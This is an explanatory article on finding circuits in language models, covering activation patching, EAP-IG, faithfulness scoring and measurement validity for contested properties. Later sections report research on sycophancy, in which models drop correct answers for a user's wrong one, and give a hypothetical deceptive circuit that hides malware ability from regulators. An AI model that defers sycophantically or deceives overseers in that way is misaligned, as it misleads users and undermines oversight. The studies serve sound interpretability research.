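# Finding circuits for behaviours that have no crisp ground truth

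## What a circuit is and how one is checked when the right answer is known

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers have published circuits for how language models choose the right name to finish a sentence, make a verb agree with its subject, and add two numbers.

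For each of these behaviours, somebody can write down the right answer beforehand, usually as a single word or number, and count how often the model gives it. Much of what people want to know about language models is harder to check. A reply can be more or less evasive, manipulative, sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) or warm, and sensible readers disagree about how much. Researchers now use the same tools to look for circuits behind such properties. The more the tools' reliability depends on having a right answer, the less these results can be trusted.

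### Inside a transformer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers. It dates from 2019 and is tiny by present standards, but it is still the field's favourite model to study.

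Each layer has attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small) and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head working at the last word can pick out an earlier word and copy something from it. The MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information there.

The components communicate through the residual stream, which is a running sum. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a kind of memory that each layer reads from and writes to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the computation in layer *i* as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where r is the stream, a the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP. Because each layer adds to the stream, a head in layer 10 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote. After the last layer, the model converts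 the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

Because the components' outputs are added together, the model is easy to draw as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge carries one component's output into a later component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. Researchers hope to find a small one, and Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1 to 2% of the edges. Some researchers treat single neurons as the nodes instead.

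### Activation patching, step by step

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The next word after "When Mary and John went to the store ..." should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The task is also practical, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains, because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because researchers can vary the names, places and sentence patterns at will.

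An experiment needs a metric, a single number that measures the behaviour. Here the metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

It also needs a second prompt. Hanna and colleagues corrupt the sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a bottle of milk to". The grammar stays the same, but Mary and John are now about equally likely recipients, so the logit difference falls to roughly zero. The clean and corrupted prompts form the contrast, the pair of conditions whose difference the circuit has to explain.

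In activation patching, researchers run the model on both prompts and save the internal values. They then run it on the clean prompt again, but replace the value at one head with the one saved from the corrupted run and let everything after that head recompute. If the logit difference drops a good deal, the head was carrying information that separates the two prompts. They repeat this for every head, or every edge.

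Patching explains only the difference between the model's behaviour on the two prompts, so a head that does the same work on both, such as registering that a name should come next, will show no effect even if the model's answer depends on it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) accordingly argues that the corrupted input defines the task "to a large extent". It notes that if the corrupted prompt swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random one rather than producing the indirect object.

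Patching can also restore clean values into a corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour going, while putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In the guide's toy example, a head feeds a neuron that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace". Corrupting picks out the word embeddings, the head and the neuron, while restoring picks out only the neuron, because its clean value already contains everything the earlier parts contributed.

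Wang and colleagues used a related technique, which patches particular paths through the model, to find a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the "name mover" heads, copies the remaining name to the output. Surprisingly, when the team disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that had been doing little took over the copying.

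When a circuit has backups, scoring its parts separately can be badly misleading. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the main name movers and 0.74 for their backups, even though the main heads normally do the task. When they also held samples of later components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

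### Estimating every edge at once: EAP-IG

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each edge, which takes too much compute in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates each edge's score by multiplying the change in the upstream component's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to the downstream component's input. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every edge.

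The weakness lies in the slope. EAP measures it only at the clean prompt, and a curve can be flat there and steep a little further on, in which case an important edge gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several points on the straight line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{n}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

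Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of component u on the clean and corrupted prompts, while z and z′ are the prompts themselves in numerical form. The loss L is the metric with its sign flipped, and its derivative is taken with respect to the input of component v. Five steps (n = 5) were enough. A positive score means corrupting the edge should weaken the behaviour. The researcher then builds a circuit from the edges with the largest absolute scores.

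EAP-IG did much better than plain EAP on some tasks. For subject–verb agreement, EAP found only useless circuits until Hanna and colleagues allowed it 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG did not have this problem. EAP-IG is still an estimate, though. On the indirect object task, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while exact patching exceeded 80%.

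### How to score a circuit

Given a candidate circuit, the usual check is to run the model with only that circuit intact and see how much of the behaviour is left. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, use two formulas that are typical of current practice. Write m for the metric. In a "circuit only" run the circuit's edges keep their clean values and every other edge takes its corrupted value; in a "circuit ablated" run it is the other way round. Faithfulness F and necessity N are then

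$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}, \qquad N = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{circuit ablated})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

As an invented example, suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a gap of 5. With only the circuit intact, the model scores 3, which is 4 above the corrupted level, so F = 4/5 = 80%. With the circuit ablated, it scores −0.5, which is 4.5 below the clean level, so N = 4.5/5 = 90%. A common convention, proposed by Hanna and colleagues and followed by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, counts a circuit as faithful at 85% or above, so this one would narrowly miss with its F of 80%. Either score can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that faithfulness exceeds 100%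 whenever the circuit outperforms the full model.

Faithfulness and necessity can differ, so it is useful to compute both. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough alone, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 100%. Its necessity is zero, because the other route still produces the answer when the circuit is removed.

A high N can also be misleading, because ablating parts that the model uses for nearly everything will destroy the chosen behaviour along with the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage that the same ablation does to other tasks. A cruder check, and a minimum requirement for any circuit, is that it outperform random sets of edges of equal size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets, and every circuit outperformed all of them.

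Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria in 2022. One was minimality, which requires each component to make a clear difference to the circuit's performance once some set of other components has been removed. All 26 heads passed, though a few contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness, the other requirement, is much harder to meet. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K must still agree with the full model without K. When K is empty, this is the faithfulness test, and when K is the entire circuit, it is in effect the necessity test. The subsets in between can reveal backups. For example, removing only the name movers barely lowers the full model's performance, but it makes the performance of a circuit that omits the backups collapse.

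The GPT-2 small circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled. The circuit and the model differed only slightly on random subsets and on whole classes of heads. A deliberate search for bad cases found subsets where they differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The intact circuit reached 87% of the full model's score. The best-studied circuit in the field is therefore faithful but fails the strict completeness test, even though its task has an unambiguous answer.

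Later work often uses "completeness" for a weaker property. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as complete if little performance remains when the whole circuit is ablated at once. Their measure equals 1 − N, apart from the choice of replacement values. A recent claim that a circuit is "complete" may therefore not cover what happens when only part of the circuit is ablated.

### Testing the methods against known circuits

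All these scores measure a circuit's effects, but testing whether a discovery method finds the true circuit requires a model whose circuit is already known.

The first reference answers were circuits that people had worked out by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which tests edges by patching and prunes those that make little difference. The paper judged ACDC by how much of the earlier hand-found circuits it recovered. But those circuits are themselves hypotheses, as the completeness result for the indirect object circuit shows. Hanna and colleagues added that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still be unfaithful.

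Lindner and colleagues' Tracr, also from 2023, avoided this by building the model from a known algorithm. The researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language designed to mirror what transformers can compute, and Tracr compiles it into transformer weights. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled model, an MLP marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks. The circuit is known in advance because it is the program. But compiled models look little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and a method that succeeds on them may depend on that sparsity.

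Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, aimed for a middle way with 86 small "semi-synthetic" transformers. They trained each network to follow a known program by swapping internal values between inputs during training. Swaps at a component assigned to a step of the program had to change the output exactly as the program would, and swaps anywhere else had to leave it unchanged. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary trained models. On the 16 models in their main test, ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, while plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that each model performs only one small algorithm. Such models are also not easy to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 programs to the collection, in which 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour, one program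 did not compile in time, and 8 networks were usable.

In 2025 Mueller and colleagues combined these ideas in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It fixes four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions), four ordinary language models, and the corrupted partner of every prompt. It scores each method on a series of circuits, from very small to very large, rather than on a single circuit. One of its two summary scores is the average distance between a method's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1, so zero is perfect. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and EAP-IG scored 0.03. EAP-IG had the best average overall.

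In the MIB results for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the models, EAP-IG's distance from the ideal rose from 0.00 on indirect objects to 0.22 on the harder science questions. That is one model and one method, but it suggests that results from template sentences may not carry over even to other tasks with an answer key. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model in the InterpBench manner, so that they knew its true edges. On this model, a score of 1 means that a method ranks every true edge above every false one, and guessing gives about 0.5. The two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81, while exact patching of single edges, which EAP-IG is meant to approximate, scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave exact patching too few examples, and note that testing edges one by one can mispredict what happens when many change together.

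Other methods have since outperformed EAP-IG. In the follow-up competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), entrants improved on it by averaging several methods or by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports first place on the public leaderboard for its edge-level method, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' learned rankings beat both that method and EAP-IG on necessity. EAP-IG is still the method to understand for what follows, because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used it to study refusal and sycophancy, and because it remains the recommended default in CircuitKIT, the software library presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026).

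### What a right answer supplies

When the right answer is known, researchers can measure how strongly a model favours it. The metric is typically the logit of the correct completion minus that of a minimally different incorrect one (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*). Researchers can also construct a minimal contrast, in which changing one name changes the answer and little else. For a few tasks, there is a reference circuit to compare against. A known answer also lets researchers check whether the model can do the task. Mueller and colleagues advise that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone analyses how it does so.

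Checking a circuit does not require a correct answer. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks measures gender bias by giving the model "The nurse said that" and subtracting the logit of "he" from the logit of "she". Neither pronoun is correct, but the task works because the behaviour is a choice between two tokens at one known position, and because "man" can replace "nurse" in the corrupted prompt.

Tone is much harder to study this way. If a researcher asks why a model answers a complaint courteously, there is no single right token, because courtesy runs through the whole reply and many different wordings would do equally well. Without a right token there is no natural metric either, so a person or another model has to rate the reply. The researcher can instruct the model to be polite in one run and curt in the other, but this contrast isn't minimal, because it will probably change the length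 and content of the reply along with its tone. Seth and colleagues regard making well-formed prompt pairs as the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely on its standard tasks, and they are referring to data as orderly as question-and-answer tables. Free text also lacks the aligned positions of a template, where the researcher knows in advance which token is the repeated name.

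Courtesy has no reference circuit. Nobody has traced one by hand to the standard of the indirect object identification circuit, and Tracr cannot supply one, because someone would first have to write courtesy as a program.

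## What a circuit claim says about a graded or contested property

A researcher who looks for a courtesy circuit has to decide exactly what counts as courteous, just as a programmer would to write courtesy as a program. The researcher makes this decision less visibly, through choices about what to rate, compute and compare, and none of those choices appear in the finished claim that "these edges produce courtesy".

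### From a property to a circuit

If a customer asks a company's chatbot, "Did your last update delete people's files?", and it replies that the company takes data safety very seriously, most people would call the reply evasive. To find the circuit responsible, a researcher has to choose a definition of evasiveness, a rule for rating it, a metric, a contrast and a way of selecting the subgraph.

What belongs in a circuit for evasiveness depends on how evasiveness is defined. It could mean leaving the question unanswered, or holding back an answer that the model has. A truthful "I don't know" is evasive only under the first definition. If evasiveness means holding back, the circuit should include whatever retrieves the answer and whatever then suppresses it. If it means not answering, the model may have no answer to suppress.

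The rating rule can also affect which parts of the model enter the circuit. Raters could count how many of the customer's questions got a direct answer, or they could give an overall impression from 1 to 5. Vague or legalistic wording will probably affect the overall scores even when the reply contains the answer, so the circuit would include the parts of the model that choose the wording. Those parts mostly wouldn't enter the circuit if raters counted direct answers.

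EAP-IG needs a metric with a gradient, and a rating of a finished reply has none because the model generates words one at a time in discrete steps. Instead of the rating, a researcher using EAP-IG might therefore use the logit of "We" minus the logit of "Yes" at the first word of the reply. This finds the parts of the model that determine the opening, but it misses a reply that opens with "Yes" and then drifts into generalities. Exact patching with ratings of whole replies could catch that, but it would take much more compute.

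The researcher could create the contrast by keeping the question and changing the instructions, telling the chatbot to protect the company in one run and to be candid in the other. The circuit will then include the parts that process and follow the instruction. If the researcher instead keeps the instructions and swaps the embarrassing question for a harmless one, the circuit will include the parts that detect an awkward topic.

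A researcher who wants the smallest faithful subgraph can stop after finding one route to the evasive reply, but one who wants to switch evasiveness off needs to find every route, including backups.

Choosing between two options at each of five steps allows up to 32 different experiments, and a paper on any of them could call its result "the evasiveness circuit".

### What measurement theory adds

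Social scientists have worried about the early steps of this chain for decades, since they routinely measure things nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their methods to computer science. It separates the construct, which is the abstract property of interest, from its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into numbers. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one crude way to operationalize it. For example, income can understate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little.

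Such mismatches can do serious harm. Some American health programmes choose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care will cost, on the assumption that cost reflects need. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis of one such system in which only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, so the system could have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong patients.

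A circuit can score 100% on faithfulness even when the metric measures the wrong thing, because faithfulness compares values of that metric only with each other.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the process of measuring a concept into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things a rater can observe. The third level is the measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines or classifiers, and the fourth is the measurements they produce. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A systematized concept for this might list particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and count how often they occur.

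Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to an instrument. Raters then have to supply the definition themselves, and their definitions may differ. Crowdworkers for two well-known stereotyping benchmarks, for instance, were not told whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The problem seems common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of AI benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition or none, and a little under half came with no reported evidence or argument that they measured what they were meant to.

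The name for that missing evidence is construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and distinguish seven aspects, which are easy to apply to an evasiveness score:

- **Face validity:** the scores look plausible to a sensible reader.
- **Content validity:** the score covers what the chosen definition covers, and nothing else.
- **Convergent validity:** it agrees with other, already validated measures of evasiveness.
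- **Discriminant validity:** it doesn't simply track something else, such as politeness or length.
- **Predictive validity:** it predicts related things outside the score, such as whether customers ask the same question again.
- **Hypothesis validity:** it supports what people already have good reason to believe about evasiveness, perhaps that it rises with embarrassing questions.
- **Consequential validity:** the effects of using the score are acceptable. A company that trained its chatbot against a bad evasiveness score might teach it to blurt out private information.

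Discriminant validity is probably the most pressing kind of validity for circuits. If the score also rises with length, patching will find the parts of the model that control length, and the faithfulness figure will not show that this has happened.

Measurement theory covers only the metric, though. A researcher could validate an evasiveness score in all seven ways and still pick a contrast that changes the topic along with the evasiveness. The resulting circuit would partly reflect the topic.

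### Recognising, showing and triggering

"The circuit for evasiveness" can also mean the circuit for recognising evasiveness in a text the model reads, for writing evasively, or for becoming evasive in response to something in the input, such as a threat of legal action.

Recognising evasion, expressing it and being triggered into it each need a separate experiment. For recognition, the researcher can show the model an interview, ask whether the politician dodged the question, and measure the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". For expression, the metric has to come from the model's own reply. For a trigger, the contrasting prompts have to differ only in the suspected cause, and the resulting circuit runs from that cause to the reply. Legal threats and embarrassing questions could work through different early parts of the model but share the later parts that produce vague sentences. Studying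 only one trigger wouldn't show which parts are shared.

A model may use different machinery to recognise a property and to express it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) computed a direction in a model's internal activations for each emotion, once from text the model was writing and once from text it was reading, and measured how similar the directions for different emotions were to one another. The writing-based directions were more distinct in all seven comparisons. For one small model, SmolLM2, the average similarity was 0.36 when writing and 0.67 when reading, where 1 would mean that all the emotions had the same direction. This doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate, since one way of extracting directions may just be noisier than the other. But researchers can't assume that a direction extracted from reading will also work for writing.

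Two behaviours can also appear to share circuitry because their scores share a term. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored comprehension as the log-probability of the right word minus that of a competitor, and production as the log-probability of the right word minus that of the model's top choice. Both scores contain the right word's log-probability, so disrupting any part of the model that affects this term damages both. Changes in that term alone accounted for 96% of the variation in damage to production and 57% of the variation in damage to comprehension, so much of the apparent overlap between the two came from how the scores were defined.

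The recognition claim can be tested against three criteria that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts from the philosopher Harding for deciding whether a pattern of activity represents a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, so patching the pattern into a run on a direct answer should make the model treat the answer as evasive. A classifier trained on the model's activations can establish only that the first criterion is met. Even a pattern that meets all three on a reading task may play no role when the model writes.

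### When the property is a matter of degree

Evasiveness comes in degrees, so an experiment on it needs a scale. Many scales are ordinal, which means they give only an order. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), for example, sorts replies into five levels by the stance they take towards the user's view. The step from level 1 to level 2 may or may not be as large as the step from level 4 to level 5. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts.

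The faithfulness formula assumes an interval scale, because it divides one difference by another. Replacing every score m with am + b leaves the ratio unchanged, so the scale's starting point and the size of its units don't matter. Stretching one part of the scale more than another does change the ratio.

Suppose raters give every clean reply a 5 for evasiveness, every corrupted reply a 1, and every reply from the circuit alone a 4. Faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 75%. With the same replies in the same order, faithfulness would be 40% if ratings 1 to 5 correspond to leaving 0, 5, 15, 40 and 100% of the question unanswered. If they correspond to 0, 50, 80, 95 and 100%, it would be 95%, well above the usual threshold of 85%.

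This problem also affects tasks with a right answer, though to a lesser degree. In the earlier invented example, logit differences of 4, −1 and 3 gave a faithfulness of 80%. Converting them into the probability of choosing the right name over the wrong one raises the faithfulness to 96%. But every team can compute the logit difference for those tasks in the same way, whereas two teams that each write their own five-point evasiveness scale have no common unit.

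Researchers can report only what the ranking of replies supports, such as how often raters find the circuit's reply more evasive than the corrupted one. They then can't claim that the circuit explains a specific share of the behaviour, which is the part of the result people usually quote.

A model might also use different parts to produce different degrees of a property, a problem that a better scale won't fix. For example, it might be mildly evasive by adding qualifications but strongly evasive by changing the subject. Comparing replies from the two ends of the scale would then produce a circuit for changing the subject, and might reveal nothing about the middle, where most real replies probably fall.

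### When people disagree about the property itself

A property can be graded without being contested, as temperature is, or contested without being graded. For example, whether a language model's statement is a lie sounds like a yes-or-no question, but the answer is contested. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard account, on which a liar must disbelieve what they assert. Philosophers disagree about whether language models believe or assert anything, and a finer scale would not resolve that disagreement.

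The classic account of such disputes is the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). People who argue over whether a picture is in oils or tempera agree on what "painted in oils" means, but those who argue over whether it is a work of art may not agree on what "work of art" means. Gallie thought that arguments of the second kind could go on forever, with both sides offering respectable reasons.

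He illustrated this with an imaginary bowling championship without points or judges, in which the title belongs to whichever team plays the game best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters sincerely call their own team "the champions". The supporters agree that both speed and direction count, but weigh them differently.

Gallie set five conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must express an evaluation, apply to something with several parts, allow people to rank those parts differently, and remain open to revision as circumstances change. Its users must also know that others dispute their use of it. He added two more conditions to distinguish these concepts from "radically confused" ones, where people use one word for different things without noticing. The rival users must all appeal to a shared exemplar, and their competition must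 plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Sycophancy meets most of the five, if Gallie's "valued achievement" can be stretched to cover faults, as later writers have done. The last two are doubtful. People who study sycophantic AI may not all have the same original case in mind. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports a survey in which 94.3% of experts agreed that AI sycophancy was a problem. Yet their agreement in rating concrete cases was only 0.184, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. They may weigh the parts of one concept differently, or they may be talking about several things.

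The published definitions allow both readings. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls a reply sycophantic only if the user gives some cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift damages the reply's "epistemic integrity". *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has three facets, one of them excitement, which raters tended to view favourably. If a user shares a decent poem and the model responds with great enthusiasm but says nothing untrue, the reply would probably score high on excitement but might well not count as sycophantic under the integrity-based definition. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that sycophancy is about winning human approval, and objects that none of the measures it reviewed assesses how people perceive the reply. It suggests plainer names such as "agreeableness bias" for results obtained without human judgments.

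There is no simple way to test which definition is best. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) distinguishes two tests for definitions of manipulation. The narrow test is whether a definition captures all and only the true cases, and the broad test is whether it is also useful for design or policy. The narrow test requires agreement about the cases, which is missing, and the broad test depends on what someone wants to use the definition for.

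Jacobs and Wallach show how such a disagreement can be mistaken for a technical one. Critics of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, called it unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Mathematicians then proved that such a tool can't satisfy both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. No amount of data could settle the dispute, because the two sides defined fairness differently. Anyone making a circuit claim about sycophancy or evasiveness likewise has to state whose definition they are using. Statistical models of how raters disagree can describe the split, but they can't determine which definition to use.

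### Is the circuit in the model or in the measurement?

One response is that none of this affects the circuit itself. If certain edges make the chatbot withhold answers, they do so whatever anyone calls the result, and "evasiveness" is just a convenient label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a general view of this kind, in which a trained network contains its own explanation in the computations it performs, and a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) likewise requires the steps to match, not only the outputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) adds that experiments can certify claims about mechanisms, but that the experimental effort required grows with the inverse square of the claim's distance from the threshold that would make it false.

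A pointer has to pick something out, but the 32 evasiveness experiments may pick out 32 different sets of edges. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and think the best division depends on the researcher's aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this, accepting that one can interpret a network only at a given precision and by a given metric. Their view can still be right, because different descriptions of a network can both be accurate, as a road map and a sewer map of the same city can. But this defends only the choice of edges. Nothing in the network makes them the *evasiveness* edges rather than the brevity edges, and people usually care about the result because of the label.

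Others would build the measurement into the claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that the word "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers, which makes their results hard to compare. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims about a model's internals should list their assumptions, test at least one, and say what would change if it failed. It notes that even the well-known paper on the indirect object circuit didn't state its assumptions. An evasiveness claim written to this standard might read: "In this model, these 400 edges account for 80% of the rise in this judge's count of unanswered questions when the instructions say to protect the company."

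A claim about one judge's count is much easier to defend than a claim about the property itself, but much less interesting. If every result holds only for its own rating rule, two teams with different rules can never contradict each other. Researchers can make a broader claim if they show convergent validity, meaning that several defensible definitions and contrasts lead to largely the same edges. If the edges differ, that is also a finding. The measures must have different weaknesses, however, because measures with the same flaw can agree and still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores that also treat arrests as a record of crime. Similarly, two judge models could agree because both mistake short replies for evasive ones.

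A third group would break the broad property into narrower behaviours before looking for circuits. The best evidence for this approach comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025). In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, they compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behaviour they computed a trait direction, which is the average internal state over examples with the behaviour minus the average over examples without it. In the early layers of a Qwen3 model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The praise direction was nearly unrelated to both throughout. Steering the model, by adding or subtracting one direction while it ran, changed the corresponding behaviour and mostly did not change the others.

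These are directions, not circuits, so they don't show which edges produce each behaviour. But they make it risky to assume that a single circuit produces everything called "sycophancy". *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) aims to divide sycophantic agreement further. There are also practical reasons to divide broad labels. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that a researcher might call deceptive: one hides from regulators that a model can write malware, another withholds celebrities' home addresses, and another declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. A developer would want to remove only the first.

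*Sycophancy as Material Failure* objects that finer categories only move the argument to a new boundary. The objection is to a proposed taxonomy of sycophancy with eight cells, where people can still disagree about which cell a reply belongs in. Vennemeyer and colleagues' categories partly support this objection. Whether a model has endorsed "18 − 12 = 5" is indisputable, but for praise they had to decide that "perfectly adequate" doesn't count and "terribly effective" does. They also did not try to separate sycophantic praise from deserved praise, which is surely the distinction many people care about most.

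Splitting a property into parts helps when at least some of the parts have a clear rule, though the rest still need a stated definition. Researchers have tended to start with the parts that have known correct answers.

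## Studies that swap the behaviour for a question with a right answer

Most work on the mechanisms of sycophancy studies one narrow version of it, in which a model that can answer a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer the user has stated. Nobody has to rate the reply, because the model either keeps the right answer or doesn't, and the metric can again be a difference between two logits. An early example is *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), which used path patching to find the 64 attention heads that most affect whether a model keeps its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?"

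### When the model's preference shifts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, partly to avoid relying on a judge model. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to the questions, always naming a wrong option. The seven models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, and the highest rate for a single model was 95.1%. These figures overstate how often the user's claim changes a correct answer to a wrong one, because they include questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Random guessing among four options would match the user's answer a quarter of the time.

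To see where the preference forms, they used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into logits as if that layer were the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the model began to favour the correct answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer otherwise. When the user had given an opinion, the model didn't strongly favour the correct answer at any layer.

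They also patched the model's internal state in both directions. Replacing it with the state from a run without the user's opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced sycophancy where the user had expressed no opinion. But they patched layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is nearly complete, so the results show little about how the opinion came to influence the answer.

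A right answer settles the metric, but researchers still have to choose which prompts to compare, and here that choice matters. When Wang, Li and colleagues varied whether users introduced themselves as beginners or experts, the sycophancy rate changed by at most 4.4 points in any model. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed wrong hints on medical questions to people of varying expertise and found that models deferred more to higher authority. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B. Their results may differ because of the subject matter or how the prompts conveyed authority, but neither result holds for sycophancy in general.

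### Separating the opinion from the answer

If patching a head changes the model's answer from D to B, the head may carry the user's opinion, or it may only help output whichever letter the model has selected. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used an extra control to separate these possibilities. In their example, the plain prompt is a science question to which the model correctly answers (D), helium. The deceptive prompt adds the user's belief that the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model switches to B. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion, but helium is now labelled B and hydrogen D. The model again answers B, which is now correct.

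The letter changes from D to B in both cases, so a head that helps output the answer should matter in both. A head that carries the opinion should matter only when an opinion is present.

Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, still chose the correct answer after every swap of labels and of option texts, and gave way to at least one wrong opinion. Llama 3.1 8B gave way on 32.8% of the questions that passed the earlier tests. The study can therefore explain why the model gives way on those questions, but not why it holds firm on the other two thirds.

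They then copied internal values from the plain run into one of the other runs and measured R, the share of the original preference that this restored. R is calculated like faithfulness, and its metric is the logit of the model's answer in the plain run (D in the example) minus the logit of the answer it switches to (B).

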